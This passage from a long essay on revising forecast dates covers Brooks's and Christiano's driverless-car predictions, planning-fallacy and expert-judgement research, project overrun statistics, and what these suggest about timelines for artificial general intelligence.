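The dates of his own reviews support him. In January 2019, before any such service existed, he wrote that "driverless" meant no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely". Whether giving advice counts as operating a car is arguable, but Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, removed most of the doubt by listing questions for reporters to ask, including whether a remote worker could set a point on the map to free a stuck car. He published that list about four years before he needed the distinction to defend the 2032 forecast.

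A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 also showed that the cars depended on people. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. They encountered more than 7,000 dark lights that day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions until the company paused the service.

The critics also have a good argument. The original 2018 post did not mention remote staff. Brooks's only note next to the 2032 forecast was that Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do this, which describes the service the passenger gets. As a passenger, he couldn't tell whether remote staff were helping the car. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) described his rides with Cruise as "truly driverless", and he withdrew that description only after Cruise disclosed how often people were helping its cars.

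How often people help is probably a better test than whether they help at all. In January 2025 Brooks cited reports of an intervention every one or two miles, which would be two and a half to five on a five-mile ride. Hubbard estimates from California's figures for the third quarter of 2026 that there was about one for every 25 rides. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the Californian count covers only stopped cars and Waymo may have improved since Brooks wrote. But if the true rate is close to the lower one, the company saves most of a driver's wage, and Brooks's economic argument is much weaker.

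Brooks has another defence that doesn't depend on remote staff. Waymo chooses where to stop, and it sometimes leaves him half a block from his house in the rain, so passengers can't choose their pick-up and drop-off points completely freely. That is true, but such a small difference is a weak defence for a forecast that was eight years off. A city planner who had relied on the 2032 date would have been badly surprised by Waymo's service in San Francisco in 2024.

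### The revision of July 2026

In late July 2026, Brooks retired his long tables and graded seven predictions before their dates. One was that driverless services would reach 50 large cities no earlier than 2028. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, relaxed the definition to count services with remote help, but not those with a safety driver in a front seat. He expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten during 2026 and did not expect it to grow fivefold in 2027.

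Relaxing the definition can't have protected his record on this forecast. It made the forecast harder to get right, because a weaker kind of service can reach fifty cities sooner. If fewer than fifty cities have even the weaker kind by the end of 2027, the original forecast holds too.

But he didn't apply the relaxed definition to the 2032 forecast, where it would have counted against him. He counted six dated predictions about cars as still open, but his table has seven if the 2032 taxi service is included, so he seems to regard that one as settled. Both taxi forecasts stand under the strict definition. Under the relaxed one, the 50-city forecast probably stands, but the 2032 forecast has failed unless the complaint about stopping places is accepted.

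Brooks was also a little too certain when he called the 50-city forecast early with "It is not going to happen in 2027." Waymo grew from five cities at the end of 2025 to 13 operating areas by mid-November 2026. It would have about 44 areas by the end of 2027 if it kept multiplying at that rate, or about 23 if it added them at a steady pace. One area can cover several of the 100 biggest cities, as Phoenix and Chandler show, so the number of cities could be higher. Brooks will probably still be right, because multiplying at that rate for another year would be very hard, especially after the freeway suspension.

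He may also have underestimated Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox would determine whether driverless cars succeeded in the United States, and that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service". By December, Tesla was running driverless cars in parts of eight cities. His prediction covers the ten years to 2036, so it hasn't failed, but it looks weaker than when he made it.

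### Christiano's bets

In early 2016, Christiano bet at even odds that driverless ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed with him that he made about a dozen similar bets. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016, 50–60% in mid-2017, and below 50% by 2018. When the deadline came, he thought only Waymo's service in Phoenix might qualify, and he announced that he had lost.

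He had wanted to test the general idea that seven years is a long time and people are too confident that today's obstacles will last. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours studying the subject. Most people he asked thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on driverless cars thought it was crazy.

Looking back in 2023, he thought the evidence in 2016 had justified a probability of 30–40%. He had given too little weight to the experts, who knew about obstacles they couldn't easily explain to an outsider. He had also underestimated the gap between a system that drives pretty well and one that is good enough to use. With a lower probability, he would have made fewer bets and asked for better odds.

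Christiano still considered 10% about as unreasonable as 60%. The technology and the rules were by then ready enough for companies to open services, so the date of the tenth city depended on events that could have gone either way, including the pandemic. In 2021 Brooks had refused to accept the pandemic as an excuse for missed dates, on the grounds that optimists fail to allow for unexpected setbacks. Their views differ less than they seem to, because Christiano didn't claim bad luck and took the setbacks as a reason for wide error bars.

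Christiano thought the miss should make people trust sceptical starting assumptions more, but he called this a fairly small update. A simple calculation supports him. A forecaster who said 60% gave the miss a 40% chance, and one who said 10% gave it a 90% chance, so the miss favours the sceptic by a factor of 2.25. An observer who had trusted the two equally should now put 69% on the sceptic. Losing a dozen bets adds almost no further evidence, because nearly all of them were about the same event. Christiano also said that his other forecasts about AI had missed about equally often in both directions, though he advised readers not to take his word for his track record.

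His new figure of 30–40% is harder to assess because he already knew the result when he estimated what he should have believed in 2016, and hindsight is very difficult to set aside. The figure is best read as advice to himself for the next forecast.

### The new median

A commenter asked Christiano whether he would make the same bet again with a deadline of July 2028. He said yes, and gave a median estimate of about 2.5 years until the public could hail a driverless car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. Some of the original bets had also required the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes, and for those terms he estimated 3.5 years. He had first written 2 and 2.5 years, but changed both numbers within a minute of posting. He told readers to take the change as a sign of how unstable the estimates were.

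The first median was about January 2026. Waymo was in five cities then, and Zoox's small services in San Francisco and Las Vegas bring the total to six at most, so the milestone had not been reached. Waymo had 13 areas in mid-November, but at least one of them, Orlando, isn't among the 50 largest cities, and the company opens new areas gradually, so it is hard to say exactly when the tenth city qualified. It was probably during 2026, which would make the median less than a year too early.

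That is a good result for a median. He would probably also have won the new bet, with more than a year and a half to spare. Nobody publishes the share of commutes that Waymo could serve, so the 3.5-year median is much harder to check.

The size of the revision was also reasonable. At a constant hazard rate, a 60% chance of arrival by July 2023 implied a median wait of five and a half years from April 2016, or a date in late 2021. The new median was early 2026, a slip of a little over four years. The median wait had still shortened to two and a half years, which was reasonable because Waymo was operating in Phoenix and close to opening in San Francisco. The comparison is rough, since a service can't reach ten cities at once and the new milestone excluded smaller cities.

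### Reviews and bets as records

In a bet, neither side can quietly redefine the milestone because the other has money at stake, but the terms can still be ambiguous. After Christiano conceded, readers asked whether the cities where Cruise was operating should count, since some had waiting lists or service only at night. Even the most generous list had only eight cities, so the answer didn't affect the result. Brooks judges his own forecasts, and the hardest one to judge depended on a definition that only he could settle.

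An even bet shows only that one person thinks the chance is above 50% and the other thinks it is below. Christiano's record is useful because he also gave probabilities for the same deadline on three dates. They fell as the deadline approached, as a coherent forecaster's usually would. However, he reported no figure between 2018 and the deadline, when most of the decline must have happened.

Brooks has reviewed his forecasts every year and kept the original dates next to his comments, including some that embarrass him. Readers can easily see what he got wrong, but it is harder to see how his confidence changed. In January 2025 he wrote that even services with remote help were not going to reach fifty cities by 2028. A year later he called this "unlikely", and in July 2026 he again wrote that it was "not going to happen". He may have become less sure and then more sure, or he may only have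 varied his wording. If he had written 97%, 90% and 98%, readers could have told the difference and asked what had changed his mind.

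## Experiments and statistics on how people revise dates

Brooks and Christiano examined their own misses with unusual care, but two people can't show how most forecasters behave. Psychologists have tested larger groups on tasks that take days or weeks, and the Oxford academic Bent Flyvbjerg has compared the plans and results of thousands of large projects. Little of this evidence is about fusion or driverless cars, but it includes far more completed cases.

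### Students and their theses

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, the belief that one's own project will go to plan even though most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, studied 37 psychology students in Canada who were close to finishing their honours theses. An interviewer telephoned each student and asked for a best estimate of the completion date, as well as the dates they would expect if everything went as well or as badly as it could. The course coordinator recorded when each student submitted the thesis.

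| | Average days after the call | Students who had finished by their date |
|---|---|---|
| If everything went well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| If everything went badly | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| Actual completion | 55.5 | |

About half the students finished by their worst-case date, so it was effectively a median forecast. The worst-case dates were wrong by about 23 days on average, the same as the best estimates, because some were much too late. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't submitted a thesis two semesters later. The best estimates were still informative, since students who predicted they would take longer generally did.

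The students might have been reporting hopes rather than beliefs, so Buehler and colleagues asked another group how sure they were. These students were 74% certain of finishing a piece of academic work by the time they had predicted, and 37% of them did. Those who knew the researchers would check their forecasts were just as optimistic as the rest.

A third group thought aloud while predicting. Plans for the task made up 71% of their thoughts, possible obstacles 3% and past problems 1%.

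### Why remembering past delays didn't help

In the fourth experiment, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer assignment that took about an hour. They remembered usually finishing such work about a day before the deadline. Some students described this history just before predicting when they would finish, and were told to keep it in mind. They predicted 5.3 days on average, close to the 5.5 days predicted by a control group that recalled the past only afterwards. The first group actually took 6.3 days and the control group took 6.8.

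Another group also had to use their memories to work out when they would finish this assignment if they kept to their usual habit, and then write a plausible story in which that happened. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0. The bias disappeared because forecasts that were too late now balanced those that were too early, but the error was still about two days in every group.

Buehler and colleagues think that people explain away their past delays. Students who finished late saw the reasons for their timing as more temporary and more specific to the task than students who finished on time did. Such explanations can be true and still lead people to underestimate the chance of another delay. If a project faces ten independent obstacles, each with a 10% chance of delaying it, the chance of at least one delay is about 65%. Even if the obstacle that delayed one project never recurs, the next project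 will face ten others.

None of these students had to choose a new date after missing one. The closest evidence comes from older laboratory work that Buehler and colleagues describe, in which people planned errands in an imaginary town. These people typically overestimated how much they could do in the time available, and kept doing so after repeated feedback that they had fallen short.

The fourth experiment is also relevant to the argument that ambitious dates speed up work. Students with a two-week deadline took 9.1 days, while those with a one-week deadline took 4.3, so an enforced deadline can change the pace. But students who made later, more realistic predictions did not finish significantly later than the others. An honest forecast therefore need not slow people down, at least when it is private and the task is short.

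In a fifth experiment, observers relied more on a student's past record than the student did, and they overestimated how long the student would take. Someone who has watched a company miss several dates may likewise trust the next one too little.

These students had no investors to please, so people can be too optimistic even without an incentive to promise early dates. The experiments can't show how much of a company's optimism would remain without that incentive. The students were also doing work that other students had done before, while the builders of a first fusion plant have no earlier plant to learn from.

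### When it makes sense to stop waiting

In *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers’ willingness to wait for delayed outcomes*, McGuire and Kable studied people waiting for a reward without knowing when it would come. Whether they should keep waiting depends on the distribution of delays. If every delay up to a fixed maximum is equally likely, the expected remaining wait shrinks with each second, so anyone who was right to start waiting should continue. If most delays are short and a few are extremely long, someone who has already waited a while is probably in one of the long ones and may do better to give up.

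People can learn which pattern of delays they face. In *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, participants were about three times as likely to quit at any given moment when a few delays were very long as when the delays were evenly spread. *Decision makers calibrate behavioral persistence on the basis of time-interval experience* (2012) argues that a person who gives up halfway may be acting rationally rather than lacking self-control.

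The participants learned by waiting many times and seeing how the delays ended. Nobody has seen a wait for fusion power end, so a forecaster has to assume a distribution of waiting times, and sensible people can draw opposite conclusions from the same seventy years of waiting.

### How far experts moved after a failed forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for almost twenty years. Experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes for each question, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, according to *Expert Political Judgment*.

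Tetlock tested whether experts changed their minds enough by comparing their revisions with those that would have been consistent with their own earlier answers. Without prompting, few experts considered that their view might be wrong. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they nearly always calculated the odds as if their own interpretation was correct.

Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. According to LeCompte's review of Tetlock's 2005 book (both titled *Expert Political Judgment*), hedgehogs whose forecasts failed revised their beliefs by only 19% as much as they should have, and foxes by 59%. After a successful forecast, the figures were 80% for hedgehogs and 60% for foxes. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

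Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory, and thinks an event has a 90% chance of happening if the theory is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong. The table shows how sure the expert should be afterwards, and how sure a fox and a hedgehog would be if they revised their confidence by Tetlock's averages.

| | Coherent revision | Fox | Hedgehog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 92% | 87% | 90% |
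| Event doesn't happen | 36% | 54% | 72% |

The event has a 78% chance of happening by the expert's own figures. The two coherent revisions, weighted by their probabilities, average to zero, as the martingale property requires. The fox's revisions are too small, but they also nearly average to zero. The hedgehog's revisions average a gain of about six points, so a hedgehog can expect, even before knowing the outcome, to become more confident. Someone who revises this way could miss many dates and still feel that events were mostly proving them right.

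Faulty memory makes this worse, because experts who don't remember being wrong see no reason to revise. Tetlock's experts remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they had been, and hedgehogs did so more than foxes.

### "Off on timing"

Experts also defended their failed forecasts. LeCompte lists seven defences from Tetlock's book, including that an outside shock had interfered, that the event had almost happened, and that the forecast was right but the timing was wrong. Hedgehogs used these defences more than foxes did. Tetlock tried giving partial credit for near misses, but the hedgehogs' scores matched the foxes' only when the credit was implausibly generous.

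The timing defence makes most sense when the date was a minor part of the claim. If an expert says that a weak economy will bring down a government by 2000, and it does so in 2003, the expert was still right about something important. But in an arrival forecast, the date is most of the claim. An engineer who predicted driverless cars by 2018 and now says the timing was off is admitting that the forecast was wrong. All that remains is the view that such cars are possible, which many sceptics shared.

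The defence is still sound if the forecaster had left room for a later arrival. Suppose someone gives a technology a 90% chance of arriving within ten years and a 99% chance within twenty. If it hasn't arrived after ten years, the original forecast implies a 90% chance that it will arrive in the next ten, because nine of the remaining ten percentage points fall in that decade. The forecaster can coherently say that the technology is late but still very likely. The defence works only once, though, because after twenty years without an arrival, the forecaster has seen an outcome they gave a 1% chance and can no longer reasonably blame the timing alone.

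A forecast becomes untestable when no later date replaces the old one. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), an article Tetlock co-wrote, describes forecasters in trouble who answer that the event "will happen eventually", which no observation can contradict. The article also criticizes vague wording, since "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%. A forecaster who sincerely thinks that only the timing was wrong should be able to name a new date, say how likely it is, and say how much the miss has raised the chance that the technology will never arrive.

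Forecasts of distant events also tend to be less accurate. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) reports that in Tetlock's study, the accuracy of both specialists and generalists fell as events became more distant, at a rate that depended on the region, period and subject. It adds that this result is often exaggerated into the claim that forecasting is futile beyond three or five years, which the study did not test. The forecasts concerned politics and economics, so they support giving a wider range to a fusion date thirty years away than to one five years away, but they don't establish how wide either range should be.

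### Overruns by type of project

Flyvbjerg's database of more than 16,000 projects gives a better idea of how wide that range should be. Only 8.5% of the projects met their initial estimates of both cost and time, according to The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023).

Overruns differ greatly by project type. The Lowy Institute's *Why big projects fail* puts solar, wind, electricity grids, fossil-fuel plants and roads at the easy end, and nuclear power, Olympic Games, information technology, hydroelectric dams and defence at the hard end. Lin notes in *The sobering reality of project cost overruns* that nuclear storage has the worst average cost overrun, at 238%.

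Averages can hide how uneven the overruns are. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, reports that 18% of information technology projects went more than 50% over budget, and that the average overrun among those was 447%. Those projects add about 80 percentage points to the average overrun for all information technology projects. Flyvbjerg calls this a fat tail, meaning extreme results are much more common than people expect. Scotland's parliament building went 978% over budget, according to Next Big Idea Club.

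Most of these figures are about money, and a cost overrun doesn't translate directly into a delay. Flyvbjerg gives both for nuclear power plants, in a passage reproduced in energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. The plants cost 120% more than planned on average and took 65% longer. By coincidence, the Canadian students took 64% longer than their best estimates.

### Correcting a stated date

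Reference class forecasting uses such records to correct a plan. The Project Management Institute's *Planning for the planning fallacy* traces the method to Kahneman's idea of an outside view, which means estimating how long a project will take from how long similar projects usually take. The forecaster collects similar projects, works out the distribution of their results, and compares the new project with it. Flyvbjerg simplified this by comparing the predicted and actual costs of a large sample of projects.

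Suppose a company says its fusion plant will be running in ten years, and a forecaster adjusts this estimate using the record of nuclear plants. Adding their average delay of 65% gives an average wait of 16.5 years. To find the median, the forecaster also has to assume how the delays are spread around their average.

The simplest assumption is that no plant finishes early and that the hazard rate is constant after the planned date. The chance of a delay longer than *d* years is then e^(−*d*/6.5). To make long delays more likely, the forecaster can treat the hazard rate as unknown and use the gamma formula with *a* = 2 and *b* = 6.5, which makes the chance (6.5/(6.5 + *d*))^2. The average delay is 6.5 years in both cases.

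| Chance that the plant is running | Constant hazard | Unknown hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.7 years | 10.4 years |
| 50% | 14.5 years | 12.7 years |
| 90% | 25.0 years | 24.1 years |
| 99% | 39.9 years | 68.5 years |

Assuming a constant hazard, the stated ten years become a median of 14.5 years, with a range of about 11 to 25. In one old example that happens to fit, British Columbia joined Canada in 1871 on condition that a railway reach the west coast within ten years, and the builders took 14.

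The median is earlier with the fatter tail because a few extremely late projects account for more of the average delay. In both cases the average is later than the median, so a forecaster who adds 65% to every date will be too pessimistic about most projects.

TAE said in December 2025 that its first plant would produce power in 2031. Under the constant hazard, the median date for first power is in the second half of 2034, and there is a 90% chance of it by the end of 2040.

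The correction can also be used to estimate the remaining wait after a miss. If the ten-year plant is still unfinished five years after its planned date, the median further wait is 4.5 years with a constant hazard. With an unknown hazard, it is 4.8 years, up from 2.7 years on the planned date. A new date about five years away would therefore be a reasonable revision, even though it pushes completion back again.

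If planners have already allowed for delay, the method's correction counts it twice. Planners who know that readers will add several years may also announce earlier dates. The reference class also leaves out abandoned plants, because only finished projects have a final overrun.

### Does a first fusion plant belong to any class?

Planners often object that their project is too new to compare with anything. The essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends the outside view for projects "broadly similar" to earlier ones, which leaves some room for this objection. A first fusion plant, for example, has no close predecessors.

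According to the Lowy Institute's summary, Flyvbjerg and Gardner reply that projects are "never as unique as proponents think". A fusion plant still needs a site, permits, contractors, large, precise components and years of steady funding, and any of these can delay an ordinary power station. The students in Buehler's studies also treated each delay as a special case, so a planner's belief that a project is unique is weak evidence that it will avoid the usual delays.

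This reply is convincing about construction but not about physics. The builders of a conventional nuclear plant know that the finished reactor will work, while a fusion company may finish its machine and find that the plasma does not behave as expected. The forecaster has to add that risk separately. With a 20% chance that the design never works, the constant-hazard median for the ten-year plant rises from 14.5 to 16.4 years. The range also no longer has an upper end, because the chance of a running plant never exceeds 80%. The nuclear record is therefore more useful as a minimum correction than as a complete forecast.

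Driverless cars fit the construction data badly for a different reason. Unlike a bridge, a driverless service opens in stages, so the overrun depends on which stage counts as the opening. However, a company that has opened in several cities has its own reference class. Anyone can now forecast Waymo's next opening from how long earlier cities took to get from the announcement to the first public rides. A fusion company won't have a comparable record until it has built several plants.

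## What carries over to forecasts of artificial general intelligence

Nobody has built an AGI, so its forecasters, unlike Waymo's, have no earlier launches to count. Many have looked to driverless cars for guidance, because these also depend on AI and famously missed a series of predicted arrival dates. Their arguments from that history vary in strength, and some now look weaker than when they were made.

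### Driving as a minimum

Brooks made the boldest of these arguments in *AGI Has Been Delayed* in 2019. He reasoned that an AI with human abilities could drive as well as a person, so AGI can't arrive before cars that drive as well as people. Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's self-driving project, had just said that driverless cars would join the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks took that as the minimum wait for AGI and expected the actual wait to be much longer. He had previously used 2200 as his own date for AGI, but by 2019 he was using 2300.

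The logic is sound if an AGI must be able to drive, because the chance of AGI by any year then can't exceed the chance of human-level driving by that year. The weak point is Urmson's figure. A reader answered Brooks with other interviews, including one in which Urmson expected small services within five years and then a gradual spread over 30 to 50. Brooks insisted that Urmson meant level 5, a car that can drive anywhere, but the reader's interpretation fits the interviews better. If it is right, most of the 30 to 50 years is the time needed to replace the world's cars, which doesn't indicate when a computer will be able to drive one. Waymo opened its service near Phoenix 17 months after Brooks wrote.

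Brooks's argument also depends on defining AGI to include driving, but some forecasters use a definition that an AI could meet without being able to drive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as an AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

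In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Driverless cars, however, still work only in certain cities. Most adults can learn to drive and almost nobody can solve a Millennium problem, so machines don't acquire skills in the order that people find them difficult. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. Seeing and reacting feel easy to us because they evolved over a very long time. Christiano wrote in 2023 that driving could easily be as hard for a machine as engineering or science.

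AI researchers seem to forecast self-driving vehicles and artificial general intelligence separately. The evidence comes from a weak source, *Thousand Authors*, a set of course slides about a 2023 survey. According to the slides, truck driving was the only task whose expected date moved noticeably later, while the same researchers gave an earlier date than before for machines that outdo people at everything.

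Even if the definition of AGI includes driving, either forecast can be used to revise the other. Suppose someone gives level 5 self-driving a 20% chance by 2040, which caps the chance of AGI by then at 20%. If good evidence about AI then persuades them that AGI has a 40% chance by 2040, they have to raise level 5 to at least 40% too. Brooks treated the driving forecast as fixed and adjusted the AGI forecast to fit, but revising the driving forecast instead would also be logically consistent.

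### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI team from 2017 to 2022, said in an October 2025 interview that "every single nine is the same amount of work". On his account, getting from a demonstration that works 90% of the time to a system that works 99% of the time takes as much work as the demonstration did, and reaching 99.9% takes as much again. Karpathy had a perfect ride in a Waymo car in about 2014, before he joined Tesla. He guessed that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, with more still to go.

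A system with error rate *e* has −log₁₀ *e* nines of reliability. At two years per nine, a car that starts at 90% reliability needs ten years to reach 99.9999%, though it will impress passengers for most of that time.

How many nines of reliability a task needs depends on what a mistake costs. If an AI costs almost nothing to run, using it without supervision pays off when the error rate multiplied by the cost of an error is less than the wage saved. The figures below are illustrative.

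| Task | Wage saved | Cost of a serious error | Highest error rate that pays | Nines needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft that a colleague will read | $100 | $500 | 1 in 5 | 0.7 |
| Unreviewed change to a live payment system | $100 | $100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| Taxi ride | $10 | $10 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 |

Christiano thought that people had generalized too much from driving, which depends on never lapsing to a degree that is unusual even among human jobs. Software engineers can write tests and check their work before anyone relies on it. Karpathy agreed about casual programming, but he thought that software holding millions of people's personal data could do almost unlimited harm if it failed. Both are right about their own examples, and an AGI by most definitions would have to do both kinds of work.

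Catching mistakes also matters when a job has many steps. An AI that gets 99% of steps right will finish a 100-step project without a mistake only 37% of the time. If checks catch nine out of ten of its mistakes, the figure rises to 90%. Mathematics is the extreme case because a computer can check a formal proof, so an AI can solve famous problems even if most of its attempts fail. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 99%.

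In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from ordinary office work. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. They project that, if the trend continues, AI will reach success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 at a just sufficient level of quality.

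Measured in nines, that is a rise from 0.4 to 0.5, or about a tenth of a nine per year. Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work would then imply about 90% in 2030, near the low end of the projection, and 99.9% in about 2050. The 2050 date is very rough because the starting figures are rounded, but it shows how AI could become useful at most office tasks this decade and still be decades away from doing them unsupervised where errors have serious consequences.

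AI models are becoming reliable at programming much faster than Tesla's cars became reliable at driving. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of programming task that a model can complete with 80% success, counted in the time a human expert would need. In May 2026 that length reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If the chance of failure is the same for every minute of a task, the model would have 99% success only on tasks of about 8 minutes, and 99.9% on tasks of about 50 seconds. Adding a nine to the success rate at a given task length therefore requires the 80% length to grow tenfold. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that the 80% length doubles every four months. At that rate each nine would take about 13 months, compared with about two years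 at Tesla.

### Excitement and track records

Lee (2025), a journalist, wrote in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* that the mood in the AI industry in January 2025 felt a lot like the mood in the self-driving industry in 2018. In May 2018, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 of its minivans, which excited Lee. More than eight years later, Waymo's whole fleet is less than a tenth of that size.

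Excitement counts against a forecast only if it is more common before delays than before successes, and one industry isn't enough evidence of that. The two histories have also diverged. Waymo didn't open a public driverless service until 29 months after the minivan announcement. In the 20 months or so after Lee's article, AI exceeded most forecasts of its progress. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

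The worst misses were in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for this kind of achievement was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

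Musk's record on self-driving suggests discounting confident dates from company heads very heavily. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) appears to support this, since only one of the five AI forecasts it had settled by September came true. But the unsigned site picks the "loudest" predictions, which aren't a fair sample. Three of the four misses were also about work: that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code and that agents would join the workforce. The correct forecast was of a gold-medal score in a mathematics contest. As with cars, the capability came before its widespread use.

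Todd compared several groups and found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Readers who took "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Multiplying the stated wait by one to three also fits Google's cars. In 2012, Sergey Brin forecast a wait of five years. His forecast took eight years to come true in one area (1.6 times as long) and about 14 years in ten large cities (2.8 times as long).

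*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, notes that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. The same discount turns 2030 into a range from 2030 to 2040. Nobody has tested the rule on waits that long, and Todd's comparison covers a period in which AI progress sped up. Still, insiders' dates deserve a discount measured in their own field, and in AI that discount is fairly small.

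### From 30% to under 1%

When Christiano conceded his bets in July 2023, he gave transformative AI, meaning systems with the economic impact of cheap simulations of any human expert, about a 30% chance of arriving in the next ten years. He now thought he should have given driverless taxis roughly the same chance. But he had studied AI for thousands of hours and cars for far less time. People who worked on driverless cars had mostly thought 30% was too high for the taxis, while the AGI researchers he most respected thought it was too low for transformative AI. If the main lesson of his lost bets was to listen to specialists, it supported a higher figure for AI, though the support is limited because he chose which AGI researchers to respect.

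In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that by November 2026 Christiano gave superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slowed development. If his 30% forecast from 2023 came from a constant hazard, it implied a 14% chance of arrival by November 2027. By the martingale property, someone who gives an event 14% can have up to a 43% chance (14% divided by a third) of one day giving it a third or more. A change of this size can therefore be coherent, although it needed strong evidence. The real change is somewhat larger, because the 2023 forecast was for AI that matches human experts, which is an easier milestone than superintelligence.

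In a 2023 paper, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. They multiplied the probabilities of a series of conditions, such as finding the right algorithms, getting AI to learn faster than people and building enough chips and power stations. Even ten conditions at 60% each give a combined probability of only 0.6%. They doubted that AI would learn quickly partly because companies had spent billions on self-driving cars that were still learning more slowly than teenagers.

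One critic objected that this counted the same delay several times. If poor algorithms or weak computers had made the cars late, the delay was not evidence of a further obstacle. The critic also argued that self-driving cars were evidence against the paper's estimates of the computing power needed. A car's computer does about 10¹⁴ calculations a second, far less than those estimates would suggest for a task that uses so much of the brain, so anyone who believed them should have been very surprised that the cars worked at all.

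Sanders called this an excellent argument but was reluctant to change his forecast much, because the cars still handled crowded car parks, unmapped roads and rare events worse than people did. However, he said in advance what would change it. His forecast would stay the same if driverless taxis spread across the United States by 2030 but remained rare elsewhere. Cars that quickly learned to drive in new countries would be a strong reason to raise it. Such commitments are rare, and easy to check for coherence. If a forecaster whose estimate is 1% says an event would raise it to 10%, they can't coherently give that event more than a 10% chance.

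### What cars and reactors lacked

The best point in Sanders's defence was that a program can learn Go by playing millions of games against itself, because a computer can simulate the board exactly and determine who won. A car has to learn from real roads, where the most informative mistakes are crashes. This difference in feedback explains why AI's record in 2026 is uneven. AI has improved very fast at proofs and programs, which can be checked quickly and easily. Where feedback is slow or difficult to get, the history of driverless cars may still be a good guide.

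Physical danger also gave regulators a reason to intervene. California could bar Waymo from its freeways after cars drove into construction zones, and each new city required testing and usually negotiation. A software company can release a better model to all its customers on the same day, which makes deployment faster but not necessarily adoption. By Todd's figures, AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared with a typical forecast of 4%, and neither GDP nor employment had changed much by October 2026.

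Fusion planners usually blamed missed dates on a lack of money. AI companies have had plenty of money, although they rely on investors for it, but many AI forecasts depend on a similar condition, which is that nobody slows development down. This condition applies to Christiano's one-in-three estimate and to most of the dates from the forecasting groups. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that rules out superintelligence within the year, Christiano's estimate implies an unconditional chance of 23%. If governments do step in and the date passes, the forecasters will have a fair excuse, as the fusion planners did when Congress didn't provide the money.

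The largest difference is that AI can help build better AI, whereas a half-finished reactor doesn't speed up work on the next one. In the autumn of 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. At that rate, ten years' progress takes just under six years, and less if the speed-up keeps growing.

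Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely accepts METR's findings that AI is speeding up AI research but doubts what others have inferred from them. People who expect a long wait mostly think the delay will come later, when AI has to gather data in other fields, and the findings have no bearing on that. Tadepalli also thinks that extra computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. The first objection is more serious because it is the feedback problem again. An AI that can improve software by itself may still have to wait months for the result of a clinical trial.

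Until 2020, sceptics of forecasts for artificial general intelligence could make the familiar comparison to driverless cars, a promise that had never come true. Now Waymo and Tesla both offer driverless rides to the public. The history of driverless cars still supports adding years to a confident date, but it no longer supports dismissing the date as fantasy.

### How the dates have moved

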